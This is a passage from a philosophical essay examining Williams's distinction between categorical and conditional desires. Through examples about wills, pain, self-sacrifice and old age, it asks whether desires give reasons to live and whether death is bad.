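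One Epicurean answer is that writing a will gave Epicurus pleasure at the time, as he imagined his friends living comfortably in the Garden. On this view, he wanted present comfort and had no real desire about what happened later. Warren objects that Epicurus could have had the same pleasure by daydreaming. Drafting a legal document and storing it safely adds nothing to the daydream, and makes sense only as an attempt to affect what happens later.

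Epicurus's argument against fearing death creates a further difficulty. He holds that the fear is "empty". Warren thinks that if it is, pleasure at the thought of events after one's death must be empty too, since one will not enjoy them when they occur. *Epicurean wills, empty hopes, and the problem of post mortem concern* (2016) suggests that an Epicurean has no need to get rid of an empty emotion if it is harmless.

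This may make Epicurus's will consistent with his philosophy, but it doesn't defend the claim that every desire is conditional on being alive. Warren notes that having such concerns doesn't show that we ought to have them. But the claim is about what people actually want, and Epicurus seems to have wanted the Garden to continue after his death.

Alice's wish about her ashes, like the wish for rain in one's native village, gives her no reason to live. Some other desires about what happens after one's death do give a reason to live. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a father wants his daughter to do well, whatever happens to him. This desire gives him a reason to go on living because he can bring her up only if he survives. If he learned that she would do equally well without him, his desire would be as strong as before, but it would no longer give him this reason.

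### Learning to want only what death cannot frustrate

An Epicurean can admit that most people have desires that death would frustrate, and advise them to give up those desires. Luper calls this "thanatizing" one's desires. As Philosophical Disquisitions describes it, a person reviews his desires and drops any that his death might frustrate, much as an academic might stop wanting a private jet he could never afford.

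One doubt is whether people can choose what to want. According to the blog, one desire can sometimes help remove another, as when the desire to stay thin helps someone stop wanting chocolate. A desire for tranquility might similarly help remove desires that make a person anxious about dying. But as the blog concedes, the desire to avoid death might equally well overcome the desire for tranquility.

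It would also be hard to know which desires to keep. Death can come at any time, and we rarely get what we want immediately, so death might frustrate almost any desire. Luper considers an easy remedy, adding an exception to each desire. Instead of wanting to become a world-famous philosopher, a person would want to become one unless he dies first. Death would then cancel the desire, and all of his desires would be conditional on being alive.

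In *Annihilation*, Luper (1985) argues that we are better off dreading death than becoming the kind of people who could be as unconcerned about it as Epicurus professed to be. His later writings describe what such a person would lack. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Luper holds that someone who makes every desire conditional on being alive is both committed and not committed to their projects, and is liable to drop them when they become difficult. Such a person might be left with little more than a general desire to live enjoyably if they live at all.

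Love is a harder problem for the Epicurean than ambition. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luper imagines limiting his concern for his wife to the wish that she flourish if he lives on. He says this would not be love, because someone who loves his wife cares about an event that will affect her even if he won't live through it. Suppose a dying man can secure his wife a pension by signing a form. If his desire for her comfort is conditional on his being alive, it gives him no reason to sign.

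Philosophical Disquisitions replies for the Epicurean that there seems to be no reason why someone couldn't pursue a long project while making an exception for their own death, odd as this might be. It also expresses doubt that love requires concern about what happens after one's death, and suggests that even if it does, an Epicurean might have something close to love, and greater tranquility might make up for the difference. The reply about projects seems the strongest. A novelist may work hard for years on a book and not care whether anyone finishes it if she dies. It is harder to imagine a husband with that attitude to his wife's future.

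The Epicurean might instead keep some desires about the time after his death. According to Warren, Luper allows an Epicurean to have "independent" desires, which come true or not regardless of what the person does, such as the desire for a fine day tomorrow. But Luper insists that these desires don't move anyone to act. Rosenbaum replied to Luper in 1989, though Warren thinks the reply leaves this point untouched. If Luper is right, the husband could hope that his wife will be comfortable after he dies, but only as he might hope for good weather. Once he could do something about it, such as signing the form, his desire would no longer be independent.

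Simon Cushing argues more generally that strange consequences don't refute the Epicurean view of death unless someone can find a fault in the argument for it. This is a fair reply to a critic who rejects the view just because it is strange. But Luper also claims that people would be worse off if they succeeded in living by it, and that could be true even if Epicurus were right that death harms nobody. *Love It or Leave It*, a chapter on Lucretius, suggests a more direct answer to the charge that the Epicurean life is impoverished. On its reading of Lucretius, we deprive ourselves when we yearn for something new instead of renewing our pleasure in the present.

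A person whose desires were all conditional on being alive might perhaps live pleasantly. But if she asked whether to go on living, none of her desires would help her answer. Luper makes the same point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writing that conditional desires cannot motivate us to live and that any reason to want to live is also a reason to want not to die. Williams's argument applies only to someone who uses a desire to decide whether to go on living, so it doesn't show that this person is irrational or that she couldn't exist. She could look forward to breakfast every morning and still have no preference between waking up for it and dying painlessly in the night.

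Luper thinks a milder version of the Epicurean advice is sensible. He recommends avoiding projects that nobody could complete in a normal lifetime, which reduces what death is likely to frustrate without removing every reason to live. The writer could plan one novel instead of a series of twenty, and she would still have a reason to want to live long enough to finish it.

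## Is any desire really conditional on being alive?

A woman who looks forward to breakfast, but doesn't care whether she wakes up for it or dies in the night, has only desires that are conditional on living. One might doubt that anyone has such a desire. Philosophers' examples often seem to be conditional on something else, such as hunger, or on nothing at all. If no desire is conditional on living, then every desire is categorical, and the term no longer picks out a special group of desires that give people reasons to live.

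The usual examples of conditional desires are mostly everyday wants. Mitchell-Yellin (2021), in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, lists a fine meal, a nice vacation and a roof over one's head. A summary of Williams on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) lists food, shelter and sex. It describes conditional desires as fleeting, and as often depending on the limitations of our biology and on our survival. But biology and survival are different conditions. A patient who gets all her food through a tube and never feels hungry is alive, yet she may have no wish to eat.

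### Hunger and changes of mind

Suppose Sam wants to eat dinner on Saturday. His wish might be conditional on his being hungry then, on his still wanting to eat, or just on his being alive. If he is alive on Saturday evening but isn't hungry after a large lunch, it would be odd to say that going without dinner frustrates his wish. So being alive can't be the whole condition. We can't imagine the opposite case, in which he is hungry but dead. Hunger seems to require being alive, much as it requires having a stomach, and nobody says that the wish for dinner is conditional on having a stomach.

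Being hungry is also different from still wanting to eat. Shaw notes that nearly every discussion of persistence-conditional desires uses appetites for food or drink as an example, but that someone may want to eat for another reason, such as to please a host. A guest with this motive wants to eat on Saturday whether or not she is hungry then. If she quarrels with her host on Friday, she may be hungry on Saturday but no longer want the dinner. A man recovering from an illness might now want to eat on Saturday because his doctor told him to, even if by then he has no appetite and no longer wants to eat.

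Williams could reply that it doesn't matter which of these conditions is right. A person must be alive to be hungry or to still want dinner, so on either condition Sam's death cancels his wish, and the wish cannot help him decide whether to live. A defender of Williams could therefore count a desire as conditional on living whenever its condition can hold only if the person is alive.

But this broader class would include some ambitions that look like good reasons to live. In the blog post *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), Chappell considers a child who wants to be a fireman when he grows up. The wish seems to be conditional on his still wanting this as an adult. Liz Harman suggests that many such wishes are really unconditional, and that the child hasn't thought the matter through. Chappell prefers to treat the wish as conditional, because this explains why someone who lost interest in firefighting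 at twelve is no worse off for becoming an accountant. He asks what we would gain by giving up that explanation and accepting Harman's account.

Suppose a nine-year-old boy longs to be a fireman and dies in an accident. Many people would say that his death prevented him from getting something he wanted. But if his wish was conditional on his still having it, his death cancelled the wish, just as a large lunch cancels someone's wish for dinner.

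Chappell could avoid this by changing the condition from "if I still want to" to "unless I lose interest". The boy never lost interest, just as Alice never changed her mind about her ashes, so his death would then frustrate his wish.

The same change is possible for Sam. Perhaps he wants dinner on Saturday unless he loses his appetite. If he is killed on Friday, he hasn't lost his appetite in the ordinary way, so his death may frustrate even this wish. We can't tell which condition he has in mind from how he behaves when his appetite comes and goes. We would need to know whether dinner gives him any inclination to be alive on Saturday. It probably does if he is looking forward to a particular dinner, and probably doesn't if he just has a policy of eating when he is hungry.

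Other examples have similar problems. Scripter's example is wanting to wash the dishes in the sink. If a man dies before washing them, the dishes are still there, and if he wanted to spare his wife the work, his death frustrates his wish. Gorman's is a man who would like to wear youthful clothes in his nineties. He presumably wouldn't want to wear them if he had come to find them ridiculous by then, so his wish may be persistence-conditional.

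Still, a desire can be conditional on living without depending on an appetite or on its own persistence. A Welshman who moves to London might want to keep speaking Welsh at home for as long as he lives, even if he becomes lazy and comes to prefer English, as he worries he will. He might want this without wishing to live longer in order to speak more Welsh, and without regarding his death as an obstacle to what he wants. A critic might describe him instead as averse to lapsing into English, which his death would also prevent. But then the thought of dying before he lapses should give him some comfort, and there is no reason to suppose that it does. The example is a little contrived, but one such person is enough to refute the claim that no desire could be conditional on living.

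### Wanting things while wanting to die

Some old people say they would rather be dead but still want things. Suppose a 92-year-old widower tells his doctor that he has had enough and would be glad not to wake up tomorrow. He still wants to eat a hot breakfast, read his newspaper and watch his football team on Saturday. He seems to be the kind of person Williams had in mind, someone whose remaining desires give him no reason to live.

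But each of these desires may give him a small reason to live, which his tiredness and loneliness outweigh. Suppose breakfast and the newspaper each count for +1, the match for +2, and his tiredness and loneliness together for −10. If his desires count in favor of living, the total is −6. If they are conditional on living and so don't count, the total is −10. He would rather die in both cases, so we can't tell from this preference whether his desires are conditional.

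The two explanations make different predictions if his burdens become lighter. Suppose a better hearing aid and a friendly neighbor reduce them to −3. If his desires had been outweighed, the total is now +1 and he is glad to wake up. If they were conditional, the total is −3 and he would still rather not wake up. If the burdens disappeared, the totals would be +4 and 0, so he would want to live on the first explanation and be indifferent on the second.

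This comparison would be difficult to use in practice, because the neighbor may also give the widower something new to live for. If he cheered up, a doctor could not be sure that his breakfast had counted all along. We could also ask which things he would be sorry to miss, as with the patient who wanted to see his daughter's wedding. The widower might be slightly sorry to miss the match and not at all sorry to miss breakfast. In that case the first desire is outweighed and the second is conditional.

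### The dilemma about pain

The desire to be free of pain is a more serious problem for Williams. Suppose a man expects to spend his last months in agony and is considering ending his life. He wants to be free of pain. Is this desire conditional on his being alive?

Many people in severe pain want to die, and they would probably say it is because they want the pain to stop. If this desire were conditional on being alive, death would cancel it without satisfying it, so the desire could not explain why they would choose to die.

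Suppose instead that the desire is unconditional. A dead man isn't in pain, so death would give this man what he wants, and the desire explains his choice. But the desire then has two of the three marks of a categorical desire, since it doesn't assume that he will be alive and it helps settle whether he will be. It lacks the third because it gives him a reason to die rather than a reason to live. So either the desire to be free of pain can't explain one of the most common reasons for wanting to die, or a standard example of a conditional desire is not conditional.

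*Morality and the Human Condition* (2020), an essay on Williams's view of immortality, accepts that an unconditional desire can count against living, and distinguishes positive categorical desires from negative ones. Using Elina Makropulos as its example, the essay concludes that a person's death could be a good thing, and they could have a good reason to die, if their positive categorical desires have run out, since death satisfies a negative categorical desire.

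This seems a sensible way to describe her, but it changes Williams's theory. People can acquire negative categorical desires while they still have positive ones. The man in agony may badly want to finish a book and just as badly want the pain to stop. We can't tell whether he has more reason to live or to die just from the fact that he has categorical desires. We also have to know which of the two each desire supports and how strong it is.

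An unconditional aversion to pain also has the surprising consequence that someone with no other desires would rather die than risk even a headache. Suppose we give the outcome −1 if the man is in pain on Saturday and 0 if he isn't, whether he is comfortable or dead. Let *q* be the probability that he will be in pain if he lives. If we count only this aversion, the expected value of living is −*q* and the value of dying is 0. The aversion therefore never counts in favor of living, and it counts against living whenever there is any chance of pain. By contrast, someone whose only desire was conditional, to be free of pain if she was alive, would be indifferent between living and dying.

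This difference is easy to overlook because both people lack a reason to live. In his lecture notes for Pomona College, Michael Green explains categorical desires as those that a person cannot satisfy by ceasing to exist. On this test, the unconditional aversion to pain is not categorical, which at least separates it from the desires that give people reasons to live. But the test also makes hunger categorical, and hunger doesn't seem to belong in that group. Shaw points out that a pill that takes away a man's appetite doesn't satisfy his desire to eat, and it is hard to see how killing him would satisfy it either. Green's test separates only desires that death satisfies from desires that it doesn't, so it cannot identify a desire that death cancels.

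### Can Williams escape the dilemma?

Perhaps the best reply is that the man in agony wants to be comfortable if he is alive, and also has a separate, unconditional desire not to undergo the future he expects. The second desire explains why he is considering suicide. Williams has good reason to accept this, because the person in his own argument contemplates suicide when he foresees some evil. The evil would give this person no reason to do so if nothing he wanted could count against living.

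However, a critic can say that the conditional desire is unnecessary. An unconditional aversion to pain explains why the man wants to die, and it would also explain why he takes painkillers while he is alive.

Milder pains suggest that the aversion to pain isn't unconditional. A man with a slight toothache takes an aspirin, but he doesn't normally feel even slightly inclined to die. If his aversion to pain were unconditional, the toothache should count a little in favor of dying. The critic can answer that it does, and that the man doesn't notice because his reasons to live are so much stronger.

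To rule out this answer, we need someone with nothing much to live for, such as the woman who has no preference between waking up for breakfast and dying painlessly in the night. If she learns that she will have a slight toothache tomorrow, she might prefer to die in the night, in which case her aversion to pain is unconditional. Or she might put an aspirin by her bed and remain indifferent about whether she wakes up, in which case she wants to be free of pain only if she is alive. Both reactions are imaginable, so perhaps people differ in this respect.

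Her indifference is much harder to imagine if she expects to wake up in agony. This suggests that the desire not to undergo a future arises when that future looks bad enough, and isn't part of every ordinary wish to be comfortable. If so, Williams can say that the wish to be free of a toothache is conditional on living, while the wish to escape months of agony isn't.

Williams might instead claim that the man in agony wants relief, a feeling he would have to be alive to enjoy. Death wouldn't satisfy that desire, so if relief were all he wanted, he would be confused to seek it by dying. But people who choose to die because of pain generally don't seem confused in this way. Those who don't believe in an afterlife know that they won't feel better afterwards, and they still want the pain to end.

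One commenter on Chappell's *Desires with Presuppositions* gives the critic some support. He imagines having an extremely painful disease that would kill him slowly. He might prefer dying quickly with the disease to dying slowly with it, but he doesn't think this preference amounts to a desire to die quickly, since what he really desires is not to suffer from the disease. Bradley similarly writes that preferences in general result from urges, aversions, likes, value judgments and many other things, and that these are more fundamental states of mind than preferences.

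If Bradley is right, we shouldn't infer a desire conditional on living just because someone would rather be alive and comfortable than alive and in pain. Anyone who dislikes pain has this preference, whatever they think about being dead. So some apparently conditional desires may just be preferences that result from unconditional aversions. This explanation works for pain because death removes what the person is averse to, but there is no sign that the Welshman dislikes anything his death would remove, so it doesn't work for him.

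### Bradley and McDaniel on "Death and Desires"

Bradley and McDaniel later wrote about Williams directly in "Death and Desires" (2013), a chapter in *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*. In a review of the collection, Eldon Soifer (2017) calls the chapter very technical and says it distinguishes desires from preferences, and thwarting a desire from cancelling it. Bradley and McDaniel argue that Williams left "categorical desire" open to many interpretations, none of which is as useful as he seemed to think for "understanding the evil of death or the wrongness of killing".

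This conclusion allows that some desires are conditional on living and others aren't. They object that no version of the distinction does what Williams wanted. For example, if we use their earlier theory of objects and conditions to define a categorical desire as one whose condition is trivial, we exclude the desire of the woman who goes on living so that she can nurse her husband if the hospital discharges him.

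We could instead call a desire categorical if its condition can hold when the person is dead. This definition includes the woman's desire, because the hospital might discharge her husband even if she had died. But it also includes the wish for rain in one's native village, which gives no reason to live, and the unconditional aversion to pain, which gives a reason to die. We could exclude these by requiring that a categorical desire give the person a reason to live. But then it would be uninformative to say that people have reasons to live because they have categorical desires.

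Bower and Fischer (2017), in *Categorical Desires and the Badness of Animal Death*, share Bradley and McDaniel's doubts about whether categorical desires matter to the badness of death, but they don't expect such arguments to end the dispute. They predict that Christopher Belshaw, the defender they discuss, will complicate the theory or accept the consequences that critics find absurd. The same could easily happen in the dispute over pain. A defender can say that "categorical" was meant to cover only desires that count in favor of living. This removes the counterexample, but then knowing that a desire is unconditional would no longer be enough to tell us that it is categorical.

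### One object, two ways of wanting it

Another objection is that the distinction doesn't divide the things people want into two groups. Mitchell-Yellin reports the philosopher Connie Rosati's 2013 point that the same thing, such as finishing a book, can be the object of either a conditional or a categorical desire. The two desires differ in what would satisfy them and in the role they play in the person's psychology.

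Suppose two sixty-year-old novelists are each halfway through a book and work the same hours. Both learn that they are seriously ill and that an unpleasant treatment might give them another year. One accepts the treatment because she wants the year to finish her book. The other had wanted to finish hers because it was a good way to spend her days while she was alive, and the book plays no part in her decision. If both die without finishing, death frustrates the first novelist's desire. It doesn't frustrate the second's, because that desire lapses when she dies. Before they became ill, this difference might not have shown in their work or in anything they said about it.

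The same is true of the other usual examples. Mitchell-Yellin lists a nice vacation among the things people want conditionally, but a dying man may hold on through the spring to see the sea once more. Mitchell-Yellin also lists fighting for justice as a categorical desire, but a tired campaigner might go on fighting only because, while she is alive, she would rather be useful than idle.

Rosati's point is a good objection to defining the two kinds of desire by their subject matter, but not to Williams, who didn't define them that way. The IEET summary comes close to doing so when it describes categorical desires as more significant, like life projects, and as the desires around which people organise their sense of self-worth. On Williams's distinction, two people can want the same thing, one categorically and the other conditionally, just as two people can live in identical houses, one as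 an owner and the other as a tenant. We therefore can't tell from a list of what someone wants whether he has a reason to live.

Altshuler (2015), in *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability*, adds that a desire can change from one kind to the other, and calls the line between them "a thin one". A man may begin with a fervent categorical desire to go on a second date. After enough dates, another may be just something to do as long as he has a Saturday night to fill. Altshuler thinks that, given enough time, many, and perhaps all, of our categorical desires might become conditional in this way.

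It isn't obvious what happens to the man's desire. It may acquire a condition, that he has a free Saturday night, which he can't have unless he is alive. Or a different desire may replace it. Mitchell-Yellin's discussion of Elina Makropulos suggests a third possibility. He thinks we might read Williams as saying that she still has her categorical desires but that they no longer grip her enough to give her reasons to go on living. Similarly, the man's desire for a date might still be categorical but now be too weak to make a noticeable difference to whether he wants to live.

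This last possibility means there may often be no way to tell in practice whether someone's desire is conditional or categorical. A conditional desire for a date gives the man no reason to live, and a very weak categorical desire gives him almost none. The two would lead to different choices only if his other reasons for and against living were almost exactly balanced. Few people are ever in that position, and those who are may not be able to tell whether the date made the difference.

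But it doesn't follow that the two kinds are the same. A categorical desire can gradually weaken until it no longer matters, whereas a desire conditional on living gives no reason to live, however strong it is. The Welshman may care more and more about speaking Welsh without gaining any reason to live longer. Altshuler mentions the thin line in partial defense of Williams's claim that an endless life would become boring, not as an objection to Williams. An immortal whose categorical desires had all become conditional would still have plenty to do, but no reason to go on living.

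## Is wanting something one must be alive to have a conditional desire?

A desire that can be satisfied only while one is alive need not be conditional on being alive. Nobody can see Rome after dying, but a woman who fights her way through an illness in order to see Rome wants to be alive next spring because she wants to see it. Her desire is not conditional on her being alive then, unlike the Welshman's wish to go on speaking Welsh at home, which he has only on the assumption that he will be alive.

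Whether a desire assumes that the person will be alive is a separate question from whether its object requires this, though the two are easy to confuse. A desire is existence-dependent if its object cannot obtain at a given time unless the person exists then, and existence-independent if it can obtain without the person. The desire to see Rome is existence-dependent, while the desire that one's children thrive is existence-independent, because they may thrive long after their parents are dead.

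A desire gives a person a reason to bring about what is needed to satisfy it, but not a reason to bring about a condition on which the desire itself depends. A tourist who needs a passport to visit Rome has a reason to apply for one, but someone who wants an umbrella if it rains has no reason to make it rain. Similarly, the woman who wants to see Rome has a reason to stay alive because she must be alive to see it. The Welshman's desire gives him no such reason because it is conditional on his being alive.

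### Definitions that merge the two questions

Altshuler describes conditional desires as "conditional on our being alive to witness their satisfaction". His examples of categorical desires are wanting to complete a project, to see the people one loves do well, and to be present at the Singularity, a predicted moment when machines overtake human intelligence. But one has to be alive to see or be present at anything. If that made a desire conditional, at least two of these three would be conditional. Presumably he means that we want some things only on the assumption that we will be there when they happen. His phrase about witnessing makes this unclear, because it also fits the desire of the woman who wants to see Rome.

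The Pomona College notes come close to the opposite mistake. Under their test, a categorical desire is one that can be satisfied only if the person is alive. This correctly includes the desire to see Rome, but it excludes a father's desire that his daughter do well, even if he is staying alive for her sake. The notes' examples of conditional desires, such as breathing and getting a good night's sleep, also require being alive, so that requirement can't be what separates the two groups.

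Gorman's formula, "I want to stay alive so that I can …", has a similar effect. Gorman expects the blank to contain projects to complete, tasks to accomplish and things to experience personally, all of which the person does or undergoes. A parent can fill the blank with caring for her child but not with the child's thriving, because that isn't something she does. Yet she may want to care for her child mainly because she wants the child to thrive.

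### The four combinations

Whether a desire is conditional on living is separate from whether its object requires the person to exist. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations and shows whether the desire gives a reason to live.

| | Existence-dependent | Existence-independent |
|---|---|---|
| Not conditional on living | Wanting to see Rome: a reason to live | Wanting one's children to thrive: a reason to live if one's living helps them, and a reason to die if one's death would help them more |
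| Conditional on living | Wanting to speak Welsh at home for as long as one lives: no reason to live or to die | Wanting the family to keep the farm for as long as one lives: no reason to live or to die |

A simple calculation explains the verdicts on Rome and on the children. Take a desire that is not conditional on living, and assign the value *w* if its object comes about and 0 if it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that the object comes about if the person lives until the relevant time, and *d* the probability if he dies before then. If we count only this desire, the expected value of living is *wp* and that of dying is *wd*, so the desire supports living to the extent of *w*(*p* − *d*).

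If the desire is existence-dependent, *d* is 0 by definition. If a woman wants to reach Rome and has a 40% chance of getting there if she lives, her desire supports living to the extent of 0.4*w*. This support falls to zero if she has no chance of getting there, but it can't become negative, so her desire never counts in favor of dying.

If the desire is existence-independent, *d* can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose a man wants his daughter to do well, and wants it equally strongly in each of three cases. In the first, she has a 90% chance of doing well if he lives and a 60% chance if he dies, so his desire supports living by 0.3*w*. In the second, her chances are the same either way, so his desire gives him no reason to live, like the wish for rain in one's native village. In the third, his death would raise her chances from 60% to 90%, so the result is −0.3*w* and his desire favors dying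 for her.

We can't make this calculation for a desire conditional on living. Such a desire ranks only outcomes in which the person is alive, so we can't use it to compare the value of living with the value of dying.

The rule about existence-dependent desires holds only for desires whose objects don't include the person's own death. A man who wants to die in his native village, for example, has to exist to do so. But if he is in the village today and has to leave for good tomorrow, his desire gives him a reason to die today.

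### Can one want something only for one's lifetime?

A person might want something only if he is alive, even though it could come about after his death, because it would be no use to him otherwise. Such desires would belong in the last cell of the table, which may seem empty at first. "Egoism and Altruism", in Williams's *Problems of the Self* (1973), contains a possible example. An egoist wants Smith to pay some money into the bank, but only because he wants to receive some himself. Smith could make the payment on Monday even if the egoist died on Sunday, so the desire is existence-independent. It also seems that the egoist's death would cancel the desire.

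However, the example shows only that the egoist's wish about Smith depends on another desire. The egoist may badly want to live so that he can spend the money. In that case his death frustrates the desire that his wish depends on, and we can't say that he wanted the money only if he was going to be alive.

A better example is an old farmer who tells his children that he doesn't want them to sell the farm while he is alive, but that they can do as they like with it afterwards. People do say things like this. The family could still own the farm next year whether or not he is alive, but he wants them to own it then only if he is. If he dies in January and they sell it in March, they haven't gone against his wishes. He has no reason to live longer to delay the sale, since he doesn't mind their selling the farm once he is dead.

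A critic might say that the farmer really wants not to know about a sale, and that knowing about something requires being alive. Another of Williams's examples shows that wanting something to happen is different from wanting to know that it has happened. An old rationalist loves his daughter, who wants to be a nun. He wants her to be what she wants to be, but he can't bear the idea of her being a nun, so he ends up wanting her to become one without his knowing it. We can ask the farmer whether he would mind if his children sold the farm secretly while he was in a nursing home. If he wouldn't mind, the critic is right about him, but many farmers would mind very much.

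Another farmer might hope to be dead before the family sells the farm. Dying before the sale would give him what he wants, so his desire isn't conditional on being alive, and it gives him a slight reason to die. Both farmers might sound equally stubborn when a buyer calls, so to tell them apart we would have to ask whether the thought of dying before the sale comforts them.

### Williams's I-desires

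Williams wrote "Egoism and Altruism" to find out whether any argument could move an egoist who rejects morality. He objects to the egoist's wanting things only for himself, not to his acting on desires or to those desires being his own. To make this precise, Williams follows the philosopher Anthony Kenny in writing every desire in the form "I want that *p*", where *p* is the state of affairs that would satisfy it. An I-desire is one whose *p* has to contain "I", "my" or a similar word, as in "I want that I see Rome". "I want that Mary has someone to look after her" is not an I-desire.

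An egoist can have a non-I desire, such as the desire that Smith pay the money into the bank, as long as it depends on an I-desire. Williams points out that an I-desire can equally depend on a non-I desire. Suppose a man wants to help someone. He may want to be the helper, in which case he would lose all interest if he couldn't do it himself. Or he may want to help because he wants the person to get help.

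The same is true of the writer and her book. She may want to finish it herself, or she may want somebody to finish it, and think she is the best person to do so. If she found a co-author who could finish it just as well without her, only the first desire would still give her a reason to live.

Williams's reason for the division comes from a dispute between followers of Kant and followers of Hume. Kantians think morality requires a leap from particular desires and emotions to universal principles of reason. Hume thinks people come to morality gradually, as their desires extend to things more remote from themselves. Williams sides with Hume. A man who wants someone to look after Mary acts on the thought that Mary needs help, and an altruist acts on the same kind of thought about more people. Williams concludes that the big step is from caring about oneself to caring about somebody else. He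 doesn't think reason alone can require anyone to take it.

He also shows that the man's desire is existence-independent. He asks the man to compare two worlds that don't contain him and differ only in whether someone looks after Mary. The man prefers the world in which someone does, which he couldn't do if all his desires were conditional on being alive. But Williams doesn't think such desires must be kind. Someone may want a sideboard to stay polished, or want another person to come to harm whether or not he ever hears of it.

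Not all I-desires are existence-dependent. Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus so that people would remember him. "I want that people remember me" has to contain "me", but people can remember a dead man. Williams notices this case but limits his discussion to I-desires that involve the person in a straightforward way at the time, such as desires to get, have, enjoy or witness something.

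This limit is a problem for his account of the egoist. Herostratus seems as self-centered as anyone could be, yet his desire for fame could be satisfied without his being alive to enjoy it. If egoists want only what they will get or enjoy, he wasn't acting as one. If wanting fame after death counts as wanting something for oneself, then a person can want something for himself that doesn't require him to exist. Williams could accept this and still say there is a large step from Herostratus to someone who cares about Mary. But then we couldn't use the word "I" to decide which desires require a person to be alive.

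### Overvold on self-interest

Mark Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, makes existence-dependence part of his definition of self-interest. He was responding to theories on which the act most in a person's interest is the one he would most want to do if fully informed. Overvold objects that these theories make self-sacrifice impossible. A person who sacrifices himself acts voluntarily and knows what he is doing, so he does what he most wants to do with full information. According to these theories, that act is what is best for him.

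In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) quotes Overvold's main example. A man who isn't rich wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college, and his only real asset is a huge life insurance policy. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident. All four sons finish college and lead happy lives. Heathwood adds that the man knew he would otherwise have had a long and satisfying life, with spells of guilt that he would have learned to overcome. He clearly gave up something for his sons, but the theories Overvold criticises imply that he served his own interest.

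Saying that he acted from duty doesn't help, because Overvold uses "want" for anything that motivates a person, including a sense of duty. Overvold also considers going back to hedonism, which measures self-interest by pleasure and pain alone, but rejects it because other things, such as knowledge and achievement, seem to be good for people too.

Overvold's solution is to count only a person's desires and aversions for outcomes that logically could not obtain at a time unless he existed then. An act is in his interest if he would most want to do it when fully informed and moved only by rational desires and aversions of this kind. Overvold argues that any other outcome could obtain even if the person didn't exist, so it appears to be logically irrelevant to his interest. The father's desire that his sons go to college no longer counts, because they can go without him. His other desires, such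 as seeing them grow up and enjoying his old age, favor living, so his death was a sacrifice.

An unconditional desire that is existence-independent can give a person a reason to live that isn't a reason of self-interest. For example, a grandmother in constant pain might prefer to be dead but stay alive because nobody else can bring up her grandson. If the desires that count towards her self-interest favor dying on balance, on Overvold's account she sacrifices herself by staying alive.

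Heathwood objects that Overvold's account excludes too many desires. If a man wants most of all for his team to win tonight, and it wins, then things went well for him in at least that respect. Overvold's account doesn't count this desire, because the team could have won even if the man didn't exist. Overvold's partial answer is that if such an event affects someone's welfare, it does so through its effects on him, and he will have separate desires about those effects. For example, the fan wants to enjoy the win, and he must exist to enjoy it.

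This is plausible for a fan who watches the match, but less so for someone whose work is at stake. A woman might campaign for twenty years for a law that Parliament passes while she is in a coma from which she never wakes. Heathwood would say that something went well for her. According to Overvold, the law makes no difference to her interests, because it could have passed without her and she gets nothing else from it. The objection seems stronger here, though people may disagree about the case. *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991) also finds the requirement that the person be alive counterintuitive. But it rejects the whole desire theory of well-being, partly because we don't think an event worthwhile if the person doesn't like it when it happens. On that view, the law did nothing for her.

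Heathwood thinks we can allow for self-sacrifice without excluding any desires. On his theory, we judge each life the father might lead by how well it satisfies the desires he has during it, not by which life he prefers. The longer life does better, so his death is a sacrifice even though he preferred it.

### Do the two descriptions pick out the same desires?

*Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views* (2015) describes categorical desires as ones that are not conditional on being alive and that give the person a reason to continue living. If desires conditional on living can't give anyone a reason to live, then any desire that does give such a reason must be unconditional. But an unconditional desire need not give a reason to live. The father in Overvold's example wants his sons to go to college whether or not he is alive, and this desire gives him a reason to die. The wish for rain in one's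 native village gives no reason either way, and an unconditional aversion to pain favors dying.

Williams could reply that he never meant categorical desires always to favor staying alive. He says that a categorical desire settles whether the person is going to be alive, and the father's desire does settle that. Williams also allows that a ground project may require self-sacrifice. But he claims that categorical desires give people reason to regard death as a misfortune to be avoided. If the father's desire is categorical, this claim needs an exception, because his desire gives him reason to seek death.

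Another reply is that a desire is categorical only when, in the person's circumstances, it gives them a reason to stay alive. The father's desire would then become categorical if the insurer cancelled his policy and he had to stay alive to earn the college fees, even though he would want the same thing just as much as before. This is not absurd, since an umbrella also becomes useful when it starts to rain. But "categorical" would describe how a desire bears on the person's present situation rather than a kind of desire, and we couldn't tell whether a desire was categorical without knowing facts such as whether the person was insured.

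Williams's best reply draws on his own essay on egoism. He could say that categorical desires are unconditional desires for things that require the person's existence, such as seeing Rome, finishing one's own book or bringing up one's daughter. Apart from odd cases like the wish to die in one's native village, these desires never count in favor of dying, so the two descriptions would pick out the same desires. The father's wish that his sons go to college would not be categorical, but a wish to earn the fees for them would be. This also fits the idea that categorical desires propel people into the future, because the person wants a future that includes him.

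But many desires of this kind depend on existence-independent ones. The campaigner wants to go on campaigning, which requires her to be alive. If she wants to campaign only because she wants Parliament to pass the law, however, she has a reason to live only as long as her living does more for the law than her death would. If she came to believe that the law would pass if she died on hunger strike, she would no longer want to go on campaigning, and her desire for the law would give her a reason to die.

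## Do categorical desires explain reasons to live and the badness of death?

Williams thinks that categorical desires give people their reasons to live and explain why death is a misfortune. One could reject either claim and still agree that some desires are conditional on living and others aren't. A campaigner's desire to go on campaigning, for example, counts in favor of living, but it may not be why she has a reason to live. Perhaps she had a reason anyway, and took up campaigning because she had years to fill.

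### Wanting simply to stay alive

The simplest explanation of why a man has a reason to live is that he wants to live. This desire can't be conditional on living. If he wanted to be alive on Saturday only on condition that he was alive on Saturday, nothing could frustrate his desire, because he would get what he wanted whenever the condition held, and his death on Friday would cancel the desire. But if he really wants to be alive on Saturday, his death on Friday would frustrate that desire.

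As Mitchell-Yellin notes, Williams thinks this bare desire to stay alive needs support from a desire for something else. If the bare desire were enough to give people a reason to live, Williams could answer Lucretius quickly, because nearly everyone has it and death always frustrates it. But his case against immortality would be weaker, because a woman who had run out of projects after three hundred years might still want to stay alive, and so still have a reason to.

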